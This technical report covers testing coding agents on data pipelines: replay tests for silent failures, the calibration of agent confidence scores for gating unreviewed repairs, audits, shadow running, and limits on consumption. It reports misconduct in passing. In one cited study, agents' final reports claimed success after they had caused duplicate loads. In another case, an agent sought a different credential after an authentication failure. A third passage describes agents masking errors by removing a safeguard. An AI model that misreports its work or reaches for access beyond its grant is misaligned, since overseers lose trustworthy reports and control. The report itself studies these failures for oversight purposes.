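def replay_test(pipeline, events):
    expected = revenue_from(events)        # counts each event once
    schedules = [
        [events],                          # everything in one batch
        [events[:2], events[1:]],          # event 2 comes again later
        [events[:2], events[2:] * 2],      # event 3 comes twice at once
    ]
    for batches in schedules:
        db = empty_database()
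        for batch in batches:
            run(pipeline, db, batch)
        if read(db, "daily_revenue") != expected:
            return "wrong table"
    return "pass"
```

| Schedule | First script | Repaired script without `DISTINCT` | Repaired script |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three events in one batch | £180 | £180 | £180 |
| Event 2 again in a later batch | £230 | £180 | £180 |
| Event 3 twice in one batch | £210 | £210 | £180 |

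The first row is the single-run test, and all three scripts pass it.

### What happened to the eleven models' pipelines

| Model | Pipelines that passed the single-run test | Silent failures among those that passed | 95% interval for silent failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0% | 7.0% | 1.5–14.5% |
| Opus 5 | 100.0% | 16.7% | 8.5–26.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 99.5% | 35.2% | 22.7–48.8% |
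| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 100.0% | 45.3% | 31.9–59.0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 100.0% | 48.2% | 32.8–63.6% |
| MiniMax M3 | 99.5% | 50.2% | 38.0–62.6% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 52.2% | 37.4–66.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 97.9% | 52.4% | 38.6–66.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 99.5% | 54.7% | 39.1–70.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 99.2% | 73.7% | 60.6–85.7% |
| Codestral | 86.0% | 79.2% | 67.2–89.9% |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol look equally good on the single-run test, but nearly half of Sonnet 5's pipelines gave wrong results on replay. The intervals are too wide to rank the six models from DeepSeek V4 Pro to Gemma 4, or to tell whether GPT-5.6 Sol really beat Opus 5. When Kothari had every model write all its pipelines again, no rate changed by more than 5.9 points, and the tasks that failed were mostly the same.

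Faulty delivery doesn't explain all of these failures. Pipelines built by Qwen3-Coder-Next and Codestral often gave wrong totals because the records came in several batches, even when they arrived in order. Excluding the pipelines that failed this easier test lowers Qwen3-Coder-Next's silent failure rate from 73.7% to 57.6% but doesn't change the rates for the two best models.

The models were generally better at putting records in the right order than at counting each record only once. Sonnet 5's pipelines passed each test with late or out-of-order records at least 98.9% of the time, but passed the weakest test with repeated records only 51.8% of the time. Opus 5's main weakness was recovery after a crash, where 84.3% of its pipelines passed.

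Letting the agent retry until it passed the single-run test hid many differences between models. DeepSeek V4 Pro passed 67.5% of these tests on its first attempt and 100% after retries. But on the same tasks, pipelines from all the models failed replay about equally often whether or not they had needed a retry.

### When a warning turns wrong tables into crashes

Kothari also tried adding a paragraph to the prompt warning that records might arrive late, out of order or twice, that the script might crash and restart, and that past data might arrive again. A second addition, tested separately, recommended a two-stage design that stores each event only if it is not already present, then calculates the finished table from the stored events.

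| Model and prompt | Silent failures | Crashes and other errors | Total failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Haiku 4.5, task only | 52.2% | 30.5% | 67.5% |
| With warning | 35.1% | 29.5% | 54.5% |
| With two-stage design | 0.0% | 32.0% | 32.0% |
| Sonnet 5, task only | 48.2% | 9.0% | 51.0% |
| With warning | 10.5% | 37.0% | 44.0% |
| With two-stage design | 54.4% | 14.0% | 61.5% |
| Opus 5, task only | 16.7% | 5.0% | 21.0% |
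| With warning | 0.0% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| With two-stage design | 0.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, task only | 7.0% | 0.0% | 7.0% |
| With warning | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The first two columns don't add up to the third because the silent failure rate leaves out pipelines that crashed. The errors listed for Opus 5 were requests that Anthropic's service refused to answer. A rate of 0.0% over 40 tasks is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7.5%.

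The warning cut Sonnet 5's silent failure rate from 48.2% to 10.5%, but crashes rose from 9.0% to 37.0%. Without the warning, about 42 of every 100 pipelines ran but produced a wrong table, and 9 crashed. With it, about 7 produced a wrong table and 37 crashed, so total failures fell only from 51 to 44.

The scripts show why. After the warning, Sonnet 5 usually declared a primary key, a rule that no two rows may share an identifier. When a record arrived twice, the database rejected the second copy and the script stopped, whereas a correct script would have skipped the copy and continued.

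For billing, a crash is usually better than a wrong table. If the marketplace's nightly run stops at 02:00, an alert can go out before any bills do, and if the run is transactional, production keeps its last good tables. The double-counted payment triggers no alert, and the seller pays £23 instead of £18. With the warning, there were 35 fewer wrong tables and 28 more crashes per 100 pipelines. The warning is therefore worth including if a wrong table does more than 0.8 times as much harm as a crash (28 ÷ 35). It may not be worth including for a table where missing data does more harm than a small error.

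A pipeline that stops whenever the queue resends a record still needs fixing. An agent told only to clear the error may delete the primary key, and the next duplicate will then silently inflate reported revenue.

The two-stage design greatly helped Haiku 4.5 but not Sonnet 5, whose silent failure rate rose from 48.2% to 54.4%, a change within the margin of error. Kothari's wording specified a check against stored events but did not cover two copies of an event in the same batch. Sonnet 5 often followed it literally and made the same mistake as the script without `DISTINCT`. In one of its pipelines, revenue came to 675 instead of 425, which is 59% too high.

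Of the 200 pipelines Sonnet 5 wrote under this prompt, 67 had some protection against copies in the same batch. When records were repeated, none of these failed silently, but 40.3% crashed. The other 133 never crashed on repeated records, but 72.2% of them gave a wrong table. Kothari noticed this pattern only after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison. It suggests that a company's own coding standards could introduce errors if they describe a safeguard incompletely.

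### Four engineers on five tasks

ArrivalBench also includes a small human comparison, in which four practising data engineers wrote 19 pipelines for five of the tasks, working from the same prompt as the models.

The engineers' pipelines passed the single-run test 68.4% of the time, less often than any model's. Among those that passed and didn't crash on replay, 57.1% failed silently, compared with 0.0% to 68.0% for the models on the same tasks. But the engineers made different mistakes from the models. Their pipelines passed only 3 of 7 tests with late records and 3 of 7 with out-of-order records, worse than every model except Codestral. On repeated records, they were about average for the group.

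The comparison was uneven. The engineers were unpaid acquaintances of Kothari's who worked at home, and nobody could verify that they had avoided AI assistants. Unlike the models, they couldn't retry after a failed test. Each test had only seven to nine usable results, so one more pass or failure would move a rate by more than ten percentage points. The experiment shows that experienced people also make these mistakes when a request doesn't mention the danger, but not whether agents make them more often.

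### How far the ArrivalBench figures carry

The schedules are designed to expose faults. A pipeline that counts repeated records twice does no harm if its source never repeats one, so Sonnet 5's 48.2% is the share of pipelines that would go wrong under at least one of these conditions, not the share that would be wrong on an ordinary night.

The paper is a preprint, and Kothari wrote or edited all 40 tasks alone, using drafts from a language model or templates for 30 of them. Every pipeline runs on DuckDB, and all the reference solutions store incoming events the same way. A different database or style of pipeline might produce a different mix of errors. The models had at most three turns and were never shown the replay tests, whereas an agent with more time and the right tools could write such tests itself.

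ArrivalBench counts discarding late records as a failure because its tasks set no cutoff. This rule is open to dispute, since some streaming systems intentionally discard records that arrive after a cutoff, as Spark's documentation describes. The rule seems right for billing but might not be for a live traffic monitor.

### Changing and repairing existing pipelines

Some ArrivalBench tasks involve changing or repairing an existing script, but Kothari doesn't report results for them separately. *DAComp* (Lei, Meng and colleagues, 2025) includes 50 tasks in which an agent must update an existing set of pipelines to meet a new business requirement, typically by editing about a dozen files. GPT-5 did best, scoring 20% on a measure that requires every part to be right and allows for eight attempts. No other model exceeded 12%. These are 2025 models, and newer ones would probably do better.

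The same benchmark shows how errors accumulate along a pipeline. On tasks that required building a pipeline from scratch, GPT-5 scored 62.0 when Lei and colleagues gave each step correct input. It scored 30.8 under a rule that gave zero to every step that depended on a faulty one. Testing only the step that an agent has edited can therefore greatly overstate how well the pipeline works.

More recent scores, on a different benchmark, are higher. *Meta-Reflective Evolution Effectively Improves Production AI Systems*, a 2026 paper, reports solve rates between 54.0% and 77.4% on Snowflake's data-eng-bench, depending on the set-up and the set of tasks. The agents had an organised summary of the relevant background and a set of tests to work against, neither of which an ordinary ticket provides.

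In *DataTrace*, Kwok, Lin and Luo (2026) inserted known faults into working pipelines and asked agents to name the table, column or other object responsible. In one case, an exchange-rate table supplied the previous day's rates, so a revenue dashboard several steps downstream showed $124 million instead of $127 million. Nothing raised an error, and a note in the issue tracker wrongly blamed the dashboard's query.

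Seven commercial models found the cause 48% of the time on average. Kwok and colleagues also checked which objects each agent had inspected. On average, 18% of a model's correct answers were unsupported, meaning that the agent had inspected less than half of the chain of evidence leading to the fault. They recognise only one chain per fault, so they may have marked down sound investigations that took another route. An agent that names the wrong cause about half the time will often repair the wrong thing. In the exchange-rate case, changing the dashboard's query could make the total look right while leaving the old rates in place.

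An agent can also create duplicates itself, by resending a request to load a batch when the service's confirmation gets lost. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) finds that in most runs where this produced a duplicate, the agent's final report claimed success. The standard remedy is an idempotency key, a label that lets the service recognise a repeated request and ignore it. The agents used these keys when they could, but only two of the eleven operations that needed a key accepted one.

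### What a sandbox test should contain

The easiest useful addition to a single-run test is to run the pipeline again on the same data and check that the result stays the same. After that, the test should cover records that arrive late or out of order, duplicate records within a batch and across batches, a crash between two writes, and a backfill. It should report crashes separately from incorrect tables.

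A team without an independent program to calculate the right answer can still do most of this by running the new pipeline once on the complete set of records and comparing that result with the results under the other schedules. This would have exposed the silent failures in ArrivalBench, because those pipelines all gave the right answer when all the records arrived in one batch.

The test needs to be checked against pipelines that are known to be wrong. Kothari wrote 42 of these, and an automatic check rejected five others because the supposed fault did not change the result. For example, repeating a payment changes a sum but not a maximum. Meng and colleagues similarly had experts introduce errors into correct programs, then revised the input data until the errors changed the output. For the marketplace, an engineer could submit the script without `DISTINCT`. If it passes, the test data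 contains no payment that appears twice in one batch.

The test should also check tables other than the one the agent meant to change. *Skill Issues* (Schneider, Ghilardi and colleagues, 2026) describes a test system for agents on Bauplan's lakehouse. The system gives the agent its own branch, records the state of the tables, and afterwards checks the changes and the commands the agent used. Read-only tasks must include a check that nothing has changed. Two of the paper's four authors work for Bauplan, but the same approach would work on any platform with branches. For a repair to `daily_revenue`, the test should also rebuild `charges` and `invoices` on the branch, since errors upstream can spoil them.

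Kothari's replay tests took only 230 seconds on one processor core to check 200 pipelines under seven or eight schedules each. Those pipelines handled small synthetic tables, so a company with billions of rows would need to replay a sample, chosen to include awkward cases such as orders with several refunds.

Even a thorough replay test misses some kinds of error. If the agent uses `order_total` without noticing that it includes tax, revenue will be equally wrong under every schedule. Finding that mistake requires comparing revenue with a figure from outside the pipeline, such as the payment company's statement.

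## Calibration studies: letting an agent act alone above a confidence threshold

A repair that passes its replay test may still be wrong, but having an engineer review every repair uses up much of the time the agent saves. Some teams therefore let the agent apply repairs alone when its confidence is high and send the rest to a person. Whether this is safe depends on how much damage a wrong repair would do and how well the confidence score predicts success.

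### A practitioner's rule

*Agentic Data Infrastructure* (Tha Data Brief, 2026) describes a small self-built system that watches jobs in the scheduler Airflow and repairs them using Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model rates its confidence in the diagnosis. The system applies a fix without review only if that rating is "high" and the blast radius is "LOW", and otherwise it alerts a person. Authentication failures always go to a person, because a credential problem may indicate a security breach. This exception seems wise, since the PocketOS agent began looking for another key after a credential problem.

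An ordinary program, rather than the model, determines the blast radius. It follows the dependency graph downstream from the failed task and returns "HIGH" if it reaches an executive dashboard, a machine-learning model or a report with an agreed deadline. Since `daily_revenue` feeds the executive dashboard, every repair to it would go to a person.

The Data Brief doesn't report how often repairs rated "high" were right. A verbal rating also can't be weighed against the damage a mistake would cause, because that requires a probability.

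### Deriving the threshold

Let p be the probability that a change is right, L the loss if a wrong change goes into production, q the chance that a reviewer stops a wrong change, and R the cost of the review and the delay. If the agent acts alone, the expected cost is (1 − p)L. With a review, the company always pays R and still suffers the loss when the reviewer misses a wrong change, so the expected cost is R + (1 − p)(1 − q)L. Acting alone is cheaper when

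(1 − p)L < R + (1 − p)(1 − q)L

(1 − p)qL < R

p > 1 − R/(qL).

Suppose a review costs £60 and stops 80% of wrong changes.

| Loss from a wrong change | Threshold | Consecutive correct repairs needed to support it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| £50 | Below zero, so review never pays | None |
| £300 | 0.75 | 11 |
| £5,000 | 0.985 | About 200 |
| £1,000,000 | 0.999925 | About 40,000 |

The last column shows how many repairs would have to succeed, with no failures, for the team to be 95% confident that the true success rate is above the threshold.

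The formula ignores the cost of a reviewer rejecting good changes. It also gives a lower threshold when the reviewer is worse, because the review is worth less, even though the agent is no safer. If q is 0.2 instead of 0.8, the threshold for a £5,000 loss drops from 0.985 to 0.94.

Rollback lowers L. If a wrong `daily_revenue` would cost £5,000 in incorrect bills and refunds, but only £300 when an engineer restores the tables before the bills go out, the threshold falls from 0.985 to 0.75. The lower threshold assumes someone always notices the error in time. If they notice 80% of the time, the average loss is 0.8 × £300 + 0.2 × £5,000 = £1,240, and the threshold is 0.94. Rollback therefore justifies much less autonomy when failures are hard to notice than when they are obvious.

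On a data branch, a wrong change costs little more than computing time, so the threshold matters only at the merge.

A person should decide on any change that nobody can undo, such as deleting the only copy of the order history. The formula still produces a threshold for these changes, but it is useless in practice because a team with ten such repairs a week would need more than 75 years to collect the required 40,000.

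A single threshold for all changes implies that every wrong change causes the same loss. *Closed-Loop Autonomous Software Development via Jira-Integrated Backlog Orchestration* (2026), a case study of automated software work, describes a step that needs human approval when its confidence is below 0.83. With the review costs above, that threshold would be right for a loss of about £440 and far too low for a loss of £5,000. The 0.8 threshold in the sample policy of Eshun and colleagues applies to confidence in the *diagnosis*, and an agent can be right that a column was renamed but wrong about whether the new column includes tax.

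### Calibration and discrimination

An agent's confidence scores are calibrated if they match how often it is right. For example, 90% of the repairs it scores at 0.9 should be correct. The agent is overconfident if its scores are higher than its success rate.

Suppose an agent gives 100 repairs a score of 0.99 each, and a wrong repair costs £5,000. All the scores exceed the threshold of 0.985, so nobody reviews the repairs. If 99 are right, skipping review costs £5,000, compared with £7,000 for reviewing them all. If only 90 are right, it costs £50,000, compared with £16,000. If a wrong repair cost £300, the threshold would be 0.75, and the same overconfidence would do no harm because the actual accuracy of 0.90 would still be above it.

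Researchers usually measure calibration by grouping answers with similar confidence scores, taking the gap between average score and accuracy in each group, and averaging the gaps. The result is called the expected calibration error, and a value of zero is perfect. A team with enough graded results can correct overconfidence with Platt scaling, which fits a curve that maps raw scores to observed success rates.

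To automate any repairs safely, the agent must not only be well calibrated but also give higher scores to right repairs than to wrong ones. In the example, the correction would turn every 0.99 into 0.90, and all 100 repairs would go to a reviewer. The ability to score right answers above wrong ones is called discrimination. Its usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. Platt scaling can't improve the AUROC because it keeps the answers in the same order.

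### How well agents predict their own success

There appears to be no published calibration study of agents that repair data pipelines. The closest evidence on whole tasks comes from software repair. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark where each task requires changes to about four files on average. A second agent, running the same model, estimated the probability of success before the work began, after seeing the finished patch, and again when instructed to look for bugs.

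| Model | Actual success | Predicted before | Predicted after | Predicted after a bug hunt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

The estimates were also poor at separating good patches from bad ones. The AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.58 for estimates made after seeing the patch and slightly higher for those made before, although with 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance. In one task, an agent correctly identified the main risk and estimated a 45% chance of success before seeing the patch. It raised its estimate to 82% after seeing a plausible patch, but the patch failed.

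All three models now have stronger successors, which may be better calibrated, though Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) give some reason for caution. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, they asked models to predict their success on 1,140 short Python tasks, and every model was overconfident. Newer and larger models were generally no better at telling which tasks they could solve, although Anthropic's Claude models showed an improving trend.

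In 512 trials, Barkan and colleagues also offered each model nine coding contracts in a row, which paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. The models had an even chance of being able to do each task. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to decline about half the contracts after experiencing failures, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before and roughly broke even. Both models chose reasonably given their own estimates of success, but those estimates were too high. Giving an agent the threshold formula would therefore not help much if the agent also estimates p.

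Confidence also doesn't become reliable as the work proceeds. Barkan and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident with each step of longer software tasks. Kaddour and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 usually became less confident, but its confidence fell about as much on successful attempts as on failed ones.

Tests on small tasks may overstate how well a model is calibrated on larger ones. In *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026), GPT-4o-mini's calibration error on the security of its code rose from 0.411 for self-contained tasks to 0.697 for changes to whole projects. Part of the increase comes from patches that wouldn't build, which the study counts as insecure.

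Text-to-SQL, where a model turns a question into a database query, is closer to pipeline code. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLMs for Text-to-SQL Parsing by Leveraging Sub-clause Frequencies*, found that models are sometimes confidently wrong, and that Platt scaling greatly improves on their raw probabilities. *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems* (2025) found that all the fine-tuned models it tested were badly calibrated on data unlike their training data. This weakness is likely to matter for pipeline repairs, which often follow a change in the data.

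### Four sources of confidence

*Stated confidence* is the easiest to obtain, because the agent only has to write down a number. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, Alves and Vermeersch (2026) measured how much work such a number would let a company automate. They had a small open model answer 10,705 questions, nearly all about a given passage of text, and it got 81% right. They then compared several scores by measuring what share of the answers could be accepted above a threshold while keeping the accepted answers 95% accurate.

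| Source of the score | Calibration error | AUROC | Accepted at 95% accuracy | The same on six new datasets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stated by the model | 0.07 | 0.57 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Separate judging call to the same model | 0.07 | 0.72 | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Average probability of the answer's tokens | 0.11 | 0.80 | 15.4% | 0.3% |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal state | 0.22 | 0.88 | 62.1% | 20.7% |

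The stated scores were useless for automation despite having one of the lowest calibration errors. They took only eight different values, clustered near the average accuracy, so no threshold separated right answers from wrong ones. The trained classifier was far better, but it needs access to the model's internals, which providers of commercial models don't usually give customers. Its threshold also transferred poorly, with a cut-off that gave 95% accuracy on the original questions giving 88% on the new datasets. The 20.7% in the table applies only if someone chooses a new threshold using graded answers from those datasets.

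Training can also make an agent's stated confidence more accurate. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded a small agent in a text-based game for predicting whether each attempt would succeed. Its calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. Much of the improvement came from learning that it usually failed, which lowered its average confidence from 0.475 to between 0.08 and 0.16. It also got better at recognising hard tasks, but not at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. A pipeline agent with this skill might recognise that currency changes are difficult but not that a particular repair is wrong.

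*Agreement among repeated attempts* needs no training. A team could have the agent repair `daily_revenue` five times on separate branches and compare the tables. Differing tables would be a good reason to call an engineer, but matching tables could still be wrong, because all five repairs might wrongly treat `order_total` as excluding tax. In *Evidence-Grounded Ensemble Diagnosis of 802.11 Packet Captures* (2026), a study of faults in wireless networks, low agreement did not predict wrong diagnoses, and the models' stated confidence stayed near 0.95 whether they were right or wrong. Repetition also takes a lot of compute when each attempt is a long series of actions.

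*A separate judging model* reads the finished repair and estimates whether it is right. The judge in the table was the same small model that had answered the questions, so it is a poor guide to how well a stronger judge could do. Kaddour and colleagues used agents built on then-frontier models as reviewers, and these were also overconfident. Telling them to look for bugs helped. In one case, the ordinary reviewer approved a one-line patch with 85% confidence, but the patch failed. The reviewer told to look for bugs gave it 25% after noticing that a later function would drop the new field. Reviews that looked for bugs cost about twice as much, $0.52 per task instead of $0.23. For GPT-5.2-Codex, they lowered the scores of good and bad patches by nearly the same amount, which Platt scaling could have done without a second review.

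*The record for that class of failure* is the share of similar past repairs that turned out to be right. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) builds a confidence score from such a record. The system finds the 50 past tasks most similar to the new one, on which the model also stated a similar confidence, and calculates the share that succeeded. It then shows the model examples from this record, asks for a revised estimate, and averages that estimate with the success rate. Across nine benchmarks and four models, this score matched or beat one based on agreement among ten attempts in 23 of 24 comparisons, using about a tenth of the compute for generation. On agent tasks, leaving out the 10% of attempts with the lowest confidence raised the success rate of the remainder by up to 8.7 percentage points. The score is useful for deciding which repairs to review first,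 but a gain of this size would leave an agent with a 60% success rate far below a threshold of 0.985.

A record of past outcomes is probably the best starting point for pipelines, because it works with any model and a team can build it from ordinary incidents. However, it needs enough cases. Tha Data Brief's system skips the model's diagnosis and reuses an earlier remedy once a failure has occurred at least three times with a success rate of at least 0.90. Three successes out of three meet that rule, but a remedy that works only half the time has a one-in-eight chance of succeeding three times in a row. The recorded outcomes must also be correct. A team that records a success whenever a job finishes would count the load in anushakovi's pipeline that left out 23% of the transactions as a success.

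### What a good record can hide

The threshold formula treats each repair separately, but an agent tends to repeat the same mistake. Suppose 50 internal reports use the renamed column, and a wrong repair to any of them costs £300. Each repair on its own has a threshold of 0.75. If the agent applies the same fix to all 50, one misunderstanding costs £15,000, while a single £60 review would cover them all. The threshold for the batch is therefore 0.995. A successful batch should also count as one success in the record, not 50.

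A second model may not provide an independent opinion either. Before the work began in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, the three models made the same prediction on 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

Rare disasters are a different problem because an agent's record can look excellent until the first one happens. If one repair in 1,000 causes a loss of £200,000, the average loss is £200 per repair, more than three times the cost of a review. Yet there is an 82% chance that the first 200 repairs won't include such a loss. anushakovi's team had a version of this problem because it had chosen its policy with small faults in mind, such as 2% of records lacking an email address.

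The most serious objection to a threshold is that it lets through the wrong repairs that look right. Across Kaddour and colleagues' models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 0.7 or higher. An agent would probably also give a high estimate to the repair that mistakes `order_total` for a figure without tax, and if that estimate is 0.99, raising the threshold won't stop the repair.

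### Thresholds for each class, audits and shadow running

Setting separate rules for each class of failure limits the damage an overconfident agent can do. *Self-healing risk tiering*, a practitioner's note, contrasts a changed file delimiter, which a system can safely correct automatically, with a financial calculation that gives different results after a model "fixed" a schema change. For the marketplace, the agent might retry a crashed job without review, repair an internal report if its confidence is above 0.75, and never publish a change to `daily_revenue` without review. A fixed program should assign the class based on the tables affected, because an agent that misunderstands a repair may also misclassify it.

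Unlike rules of this kind, random audits can show whether the scores within a class are still accurate. An engineer regularly checks a random sample of the changes that went through without review, including those with the highest confidence. Alves and Vermeersch recommend this, as do Eshun and colleagues. Without audits, the team collects outcomes mainly for low-scoring repairs and learns little about the high-scoring ones.

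Suppose the agent applies 500 repairs alone with a stated confidence of 0.99, and the team audits 50 of them. If 10% of the repairs are wrong and the auditor recognises 80% of the wrong ones, the team has a 98% chance of finding at least one error. At £60 each, the audits cost £3,000, or £6 per repair. However, fifty audits can't distinguish an error rate of 1% from one of 2%, and at a loss of £5,000 those rates fall on opposite sides of the threshold. An audit may find an error too late to stop the bills, though the team can still correct them and check similar repairs.

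Before granting autonomy, a team can run the agent in shadow mode. For each incident, the agent writes its repair on a data branch and records its confidence, but an engineer makes the repair that goes into production. The team then compares the two sets of tables and investigates any difference. This gives the team a confidence score and an outcome for each of the agent's repairs, drawn from the company's own pipelines, without exposing production to the agent's mistakes. The comparison is imperfect because the engineer can also be wrong, and both may misread the same column.

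The main limitation is the time it takes to collect enough comparisons. At ten incidents a week, a team would have 200 after 20 weeks. A class that makes up a tenth of those incidents would take almost four years to reach 200, and by then the company would have changed models several times. Zhang and colleagues found that a record from one model usually works for another with slightly lower accuracy, but fails where the two models make different mistakes. A new model should therefore run in shadow mode at least briefly. For failures that are both rare and expensive, a team may never have enough comparisons to justify letting the agent act without review.

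## Measurements of load and cost: limits on what an agent may consume

The reliability of a confidence threshold depends on the accuracy of the underlying estimate. A consumption limit doesn't need such an estimate, because a program can count queries, bytes and minutes without knowing whether a repair is right. Choosing the limit is harder, because it requires some idea of how much agents normally use.

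### How agents load a data system

In *Supporting Our AI Overlords*, Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2025) recorded OpenAI's o3 attempting 22 tasks twice each. Each task required combining data from two separate databases, and about half the attempts succeeded. They then repeated the experiment with hints, such as which column held the relevant information.

| Average SQL queries per attempt | Without hints | With hints |
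| --- | --- | --- |
| Exploring tables | 3.44 | 2.95 |
| Exploring particular columns | 3.56 | 2.57 |
| Trying part of the answer | 4.28 | 2.71 |
| Trying the whole answer | 1.26 | 1.05 |
| All queries | 12.67 | 10.38 |

Only one query in ten was an attempt to answer the whole question. An analyst who knows the tables can skip much of the exploration. The hints similarly reduced exploration, so documenting the tables well reduces the load without blocking anything.

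Agents can also make many attempts in parallel. Liu and colleagues found that extra attempts raised the success rates of two small models by 14% to 70% on BIRD, a benchmark of database questions. But when GPT-4o-mini answered the same question 50 times, often less than 10–20% of the pieces of its query plans were distinct, so the database mostly repeated the same scans and joins. Liu and colleagues also report, without explaining how they counted, that agents on Neon, a hosted version of the Postgres database, created 20 times as many branches as people did and rolled back 50 times as often.

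Repeated queries alone don't distinguish agents from other users, since *Redbench* (2025) finds many of them in ordinary cloud warehouse traffic. Some newer models also work in fewer, larger steps. According to *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (2026), GPT-5.5 typically writes one large Python program that inspects the tables, queries them and combines the results.

Models differ widely in how many calls they make. *Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 210 tasks in a simulated food delivery company's data warehouse, which has 7.5 billion rows. GPT-6 Astra averaged 23 model calls per task and scored 51.8 out of 100, while Muse Spark 1.3 averaged 250 calls and scored 20.7. A limit of 100 calls per task would probably cut off many of Muse Spark 1.3's runs without affecting GPT-6 Astra's.

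The agents in Argo-Bench scanned 986 TiB of data (a TiB is about 1.1 TB) over 9,869 runs. At Google's list price of $6.25 per TiB, the scans cost $6,160, while model fees were $14,502. The average run cost about $0.62 in scans and $1.47 in model fees. The scans were cheap partly because no query could read more than 20 GiB.

### BranchBench

*BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when agents create branches faster than people do, using scripts in place of real agents. Each step creates a branch, changes some data or the schema, runs queries to judge the result, and sometimes deletes the branch. The five workloads imitate software development, finding the transaction that caused a failure, data cleaning, a tree search through possible decisions, and a simulation with 1,000 parallel trials.

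The Columbia University group ran these on Neon, Xata, TigerData, Dolt and two set-ups of plain PostgreSQL, with a limit of two hours per workload. No system finished all five. Neon and Dolt, the two that the group examined most closely, got this far:

| Workload | Planned steps | Neon | Dolt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software development | 100 | 25 | 100 |
| Failure search | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Data cleaning | 200 | 26 | 200 |
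| Tree search | 1,000 | 33 | 170 |
| Simulation | 1,000 | 348 | Not known |

TigerData finished only the failure search. Both PostgreSQL set-ups finished the failure search and the simulation, where the script discards each branch immediately, but could not run the other three. Xata finished nothing, and its team disabled the researchers' access during the experiments.

Neon and Dolt failed for opposite reasons. Neon starts a separate compute instance for every branch, which keeps queries fast, but creating a branch took 25 times as long as on Dolt and switching to one took 1,500 times as long. Neon's service also allowed only 20 live branches, which explains most of its missing steps. Dolt creates branches almost instantly but runs them all on one server. Its reads were 5 to 4,000 times slower than Neon's as branches and changes accumulated, and its total throughput stopped growing at four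 busy branches.

Some of these results reflect consumption limits rather than database speed. Besides Neon's cap on branches, Ang and colleagues ran into undocumented rate limits on TigerData. A company that plans to run many agents in parallel should test for such limits before depending on a platform.

The database company MatrixOrigin later ran its own version of the benchmark. *Git4Data* (Gou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company's system completed the 1,000-agent simulation in 400 seconds, while Dolt did not finish in two hours. This doesn't show that the original problem is solved, because MatrixOrigin's tree search had 100 steps instead of 1,000, and its server had 64 processor cores, against 16 in the Columbia test. The result does suggest that once branches need few computing resources, the queries running on them account for most of the load. *Git4Data* identifies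 these queries as the bottleneck and describes quotas for individual branches as an open problem.

### GitLake's production traces

On Bauplan's lakehouse, 95% of branch creations take about 80 milliseconds or less, even with hundreds of thousands of new branches a week. About ten in 100,000 merge attempts result in a conflict. Sheng and colleagues say this rate is low because code generates the tables, so a conflict arises only when two people or agents change the same code at the same time.

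These figures aren't directly comparable with Neon's, which look far worse. Bauplan creates a branch by adding a pointer to a catalogue, whereas Neon's branch-creation time includes starting a machine. Bauplan's users run pipelines that write whole tables, while BranchBench makes many small changes in transactional databases. Bauplan's 300,000 branches a week average one every two seconds, but the BranchBench simulation launches 1,000 workers at once. The traces also don't show how long queries take on a busy branch, which was Dolt's weakness.

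Columbia's researchers tested other people's products and published their code, whereas the GitLake figures are summary numbers for Bauplan's own platform, from a paper its staff helped write. The GitLake figures are good evidence that low-overhead branching works in production at that volume, but they don't show how Bauplan would perform on BranchBench.

### What each limit caps

| The limit caps | Failure it catches | What gets past it |
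| --- | --- | --- |
| Tokens or steps | An agent going round in circles | One enormous query |
| Bytes scanned | Repeated scans of a large table | A join that reads little and produces billions of rows |
| Computing capacity or credits | An agent taking machines from other jobs | A slow job that stays within its share |
| Running time | Huge joins and stuck jobs | A destructive command that takes seconds |
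| Retries | A loop of failed fixes | Damage on the first attempt |
| Open branches | Abandoned branches piling up | Heavy work on a single branch |
| Rows changed or deleted | Mass deletion | One wrong value in an important row |

The accidental join shows why a team needs more than one of these limits. Suppose `orders` has 500,000 rows and `refunds` has 25,000. If the agent's query omits the condition that matches order numbers, the database pairs every order with every refund and produces 12.5 billion rows. The query reads no more data than the correct one, so a time limit will stop it but a cap on bytes read won't.

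A retry cap has to count attempts per pipeline, as the sample policy of Eshun and colleagues does. If it counts per session, each new alert starts a new session with a new allowance, and the retry loop continues.

Retry caps may also improve quality. If the verifier has a 5% chance of accepting a wrong repair and the attempts are independent, it will accept at least one of 50 wrong repairs 92% of the time, compared with 23% for five. The real effect may be smaller, since Kothari found no link between retries and replay failures, though only with agents limited to three turns.

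A cap on changed rows works best just before a merge, when a program can compare the branch with production. On a 100 GB table with a primary key, Gou and colleagues' system made this kind of comparison in 0.19 seconds when 1,000 rows had changed and in 3.27 seconds when a million had. Equivalent SQL took more than five minutes in both cases.

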